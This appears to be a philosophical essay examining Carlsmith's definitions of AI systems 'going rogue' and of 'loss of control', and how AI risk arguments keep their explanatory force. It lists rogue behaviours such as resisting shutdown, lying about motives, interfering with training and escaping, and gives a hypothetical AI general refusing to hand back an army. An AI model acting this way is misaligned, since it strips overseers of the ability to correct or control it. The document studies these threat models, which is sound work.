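In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Carlsmith says that an AI system has "gone rogue" when it engages in certain kinds of power-seeking behaviour that neither its user nor its designer intended. He lists the kinds of behaviour he means, which include

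- resisting correction or shutdown,
- lying about its motives or abilities,
- interfering with its own training,
- trying to escape from the place where it is running, and
- helping other AI systems to do such things.

A "loss of control" happens when rogue systems become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead.

These definitions are easier to apply than the ones from 2021, because people can often see whether a system resisted shutdown without first working out its objectives. They also separate cases that might all be called "takeover". If a dictator puts an AI general in charge of the army and it invades a neighbour as he intended, it hasn't gone rogue, but it has if it refuses to give the army back when he asks. Carlsmith doesn't count it as a loss of control if people freely hand over so much that AI systems end up running civilisation, even if this turns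 out badly.

Carlsmith still relies on the word "intended", but he has a better answer for unclear cases. Suppose a company's written rules for its AI system imply that it should lie to a terrorist about its safety features, though nobody who wrote the rules thought about terrorists. It may be hard to say whether the writers intended the lie. But if the rules somehow implied that the system should kill everyone, the writers would clearly have said no if asked. Carlsmith thinks that preventing such clearly unintended behaviour is often enough for his purposes.

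The new definitions have their own problems. The list includes "ignoring human instructions", which a system might do because it is confused, and the definition of "rogue" no longer mentions faulty objectives. "Rogue" is also a more alarming word than "misaligned". A later essay, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if the system could really succeed at going rogue in it, so applying this label already involves a forecast about people's defences.

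"Solving the alignment problem" now means avoiding a loss of control, building superintelligent agents, and becoming able to use their main abilities safely. It doesn't require that the systems share human values, and *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, an earlier set of notes, calls this definition "somewhat deviant". Superintelligent agents are also much more capable than APS systems have to be, so Carlsmith's 2021 probabilities don't apply to them.

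### Does plain wording lose the explanation?

In 2021, Carlsmith was willing to drop the term "alignment" and refer only to unintended or catastrophic behaviour. He kept it partly because he found the alternatives imprecise. The term "unwanted behaviour", for example, would cover far too much. He might want AlphaStar, an AI that plays the computer game StarCraft, to play even better or to help him find love, but its failure to do so isn't dangerous.

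His more serious reason is that a description of a disaster doesn't explain why anyone should expect it. He says people can talk about AI systems that cause unintended catastrophes without mentioning agents or objectives, but they still need a reason to think such systems will exist. He thinks the strongest reason is that power is useful to a system that plans towards a goal.

This is a good objection to some plain restatements. An argument that mentions only unintended damage applies equally to a faulty weather forecast that ruins a trillion dollars' worth of crops and to AI systems that steal a trillion dollars and then resist removal. It therefore gives no reason to think the damage might grow into something worse.

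A Ramsey sentence can lose an explanation in the same way. In the small theory about systems that hide their errors, X can be any property, including the property of hiding errors in testing. The sentence is therefore true whenever the two kinds of behaviour go together, even by coincidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the general worry that a theory's Ramsey sentence may amount to little more than the claim that the theory's observable predictions are correct. To keep the explanation, the writer has to add that X is something inside the system that causes it to hide its errors and would also cause it to copy itself.

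The same addition can be made in plain words. Step 3 of the restated argument already says that the systems try to gain control *because* they are pursuing the wrong goals. A writer can put the reasoning behind it in a separate sentence:

> A system that plans towards a goal its designers didn't want, and predicts that control over money, computers or people would help, will usually try to get that control if the attempt takes little effort and is likely to succeed.

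This contains the explanation Carlsmith wanted to keep, and it is plainly a factual claim that experiments can test. It also includes the conditions about cost and success that his 2021 report tended to neglect. But it is a reason to believe step 3, not a further step in the argument, so it shouldn't have its own probability in the multiplication. A reader who doubts it should lower the probability of step 3. Multiplying by a separate probability as well would count the same doubt twice.
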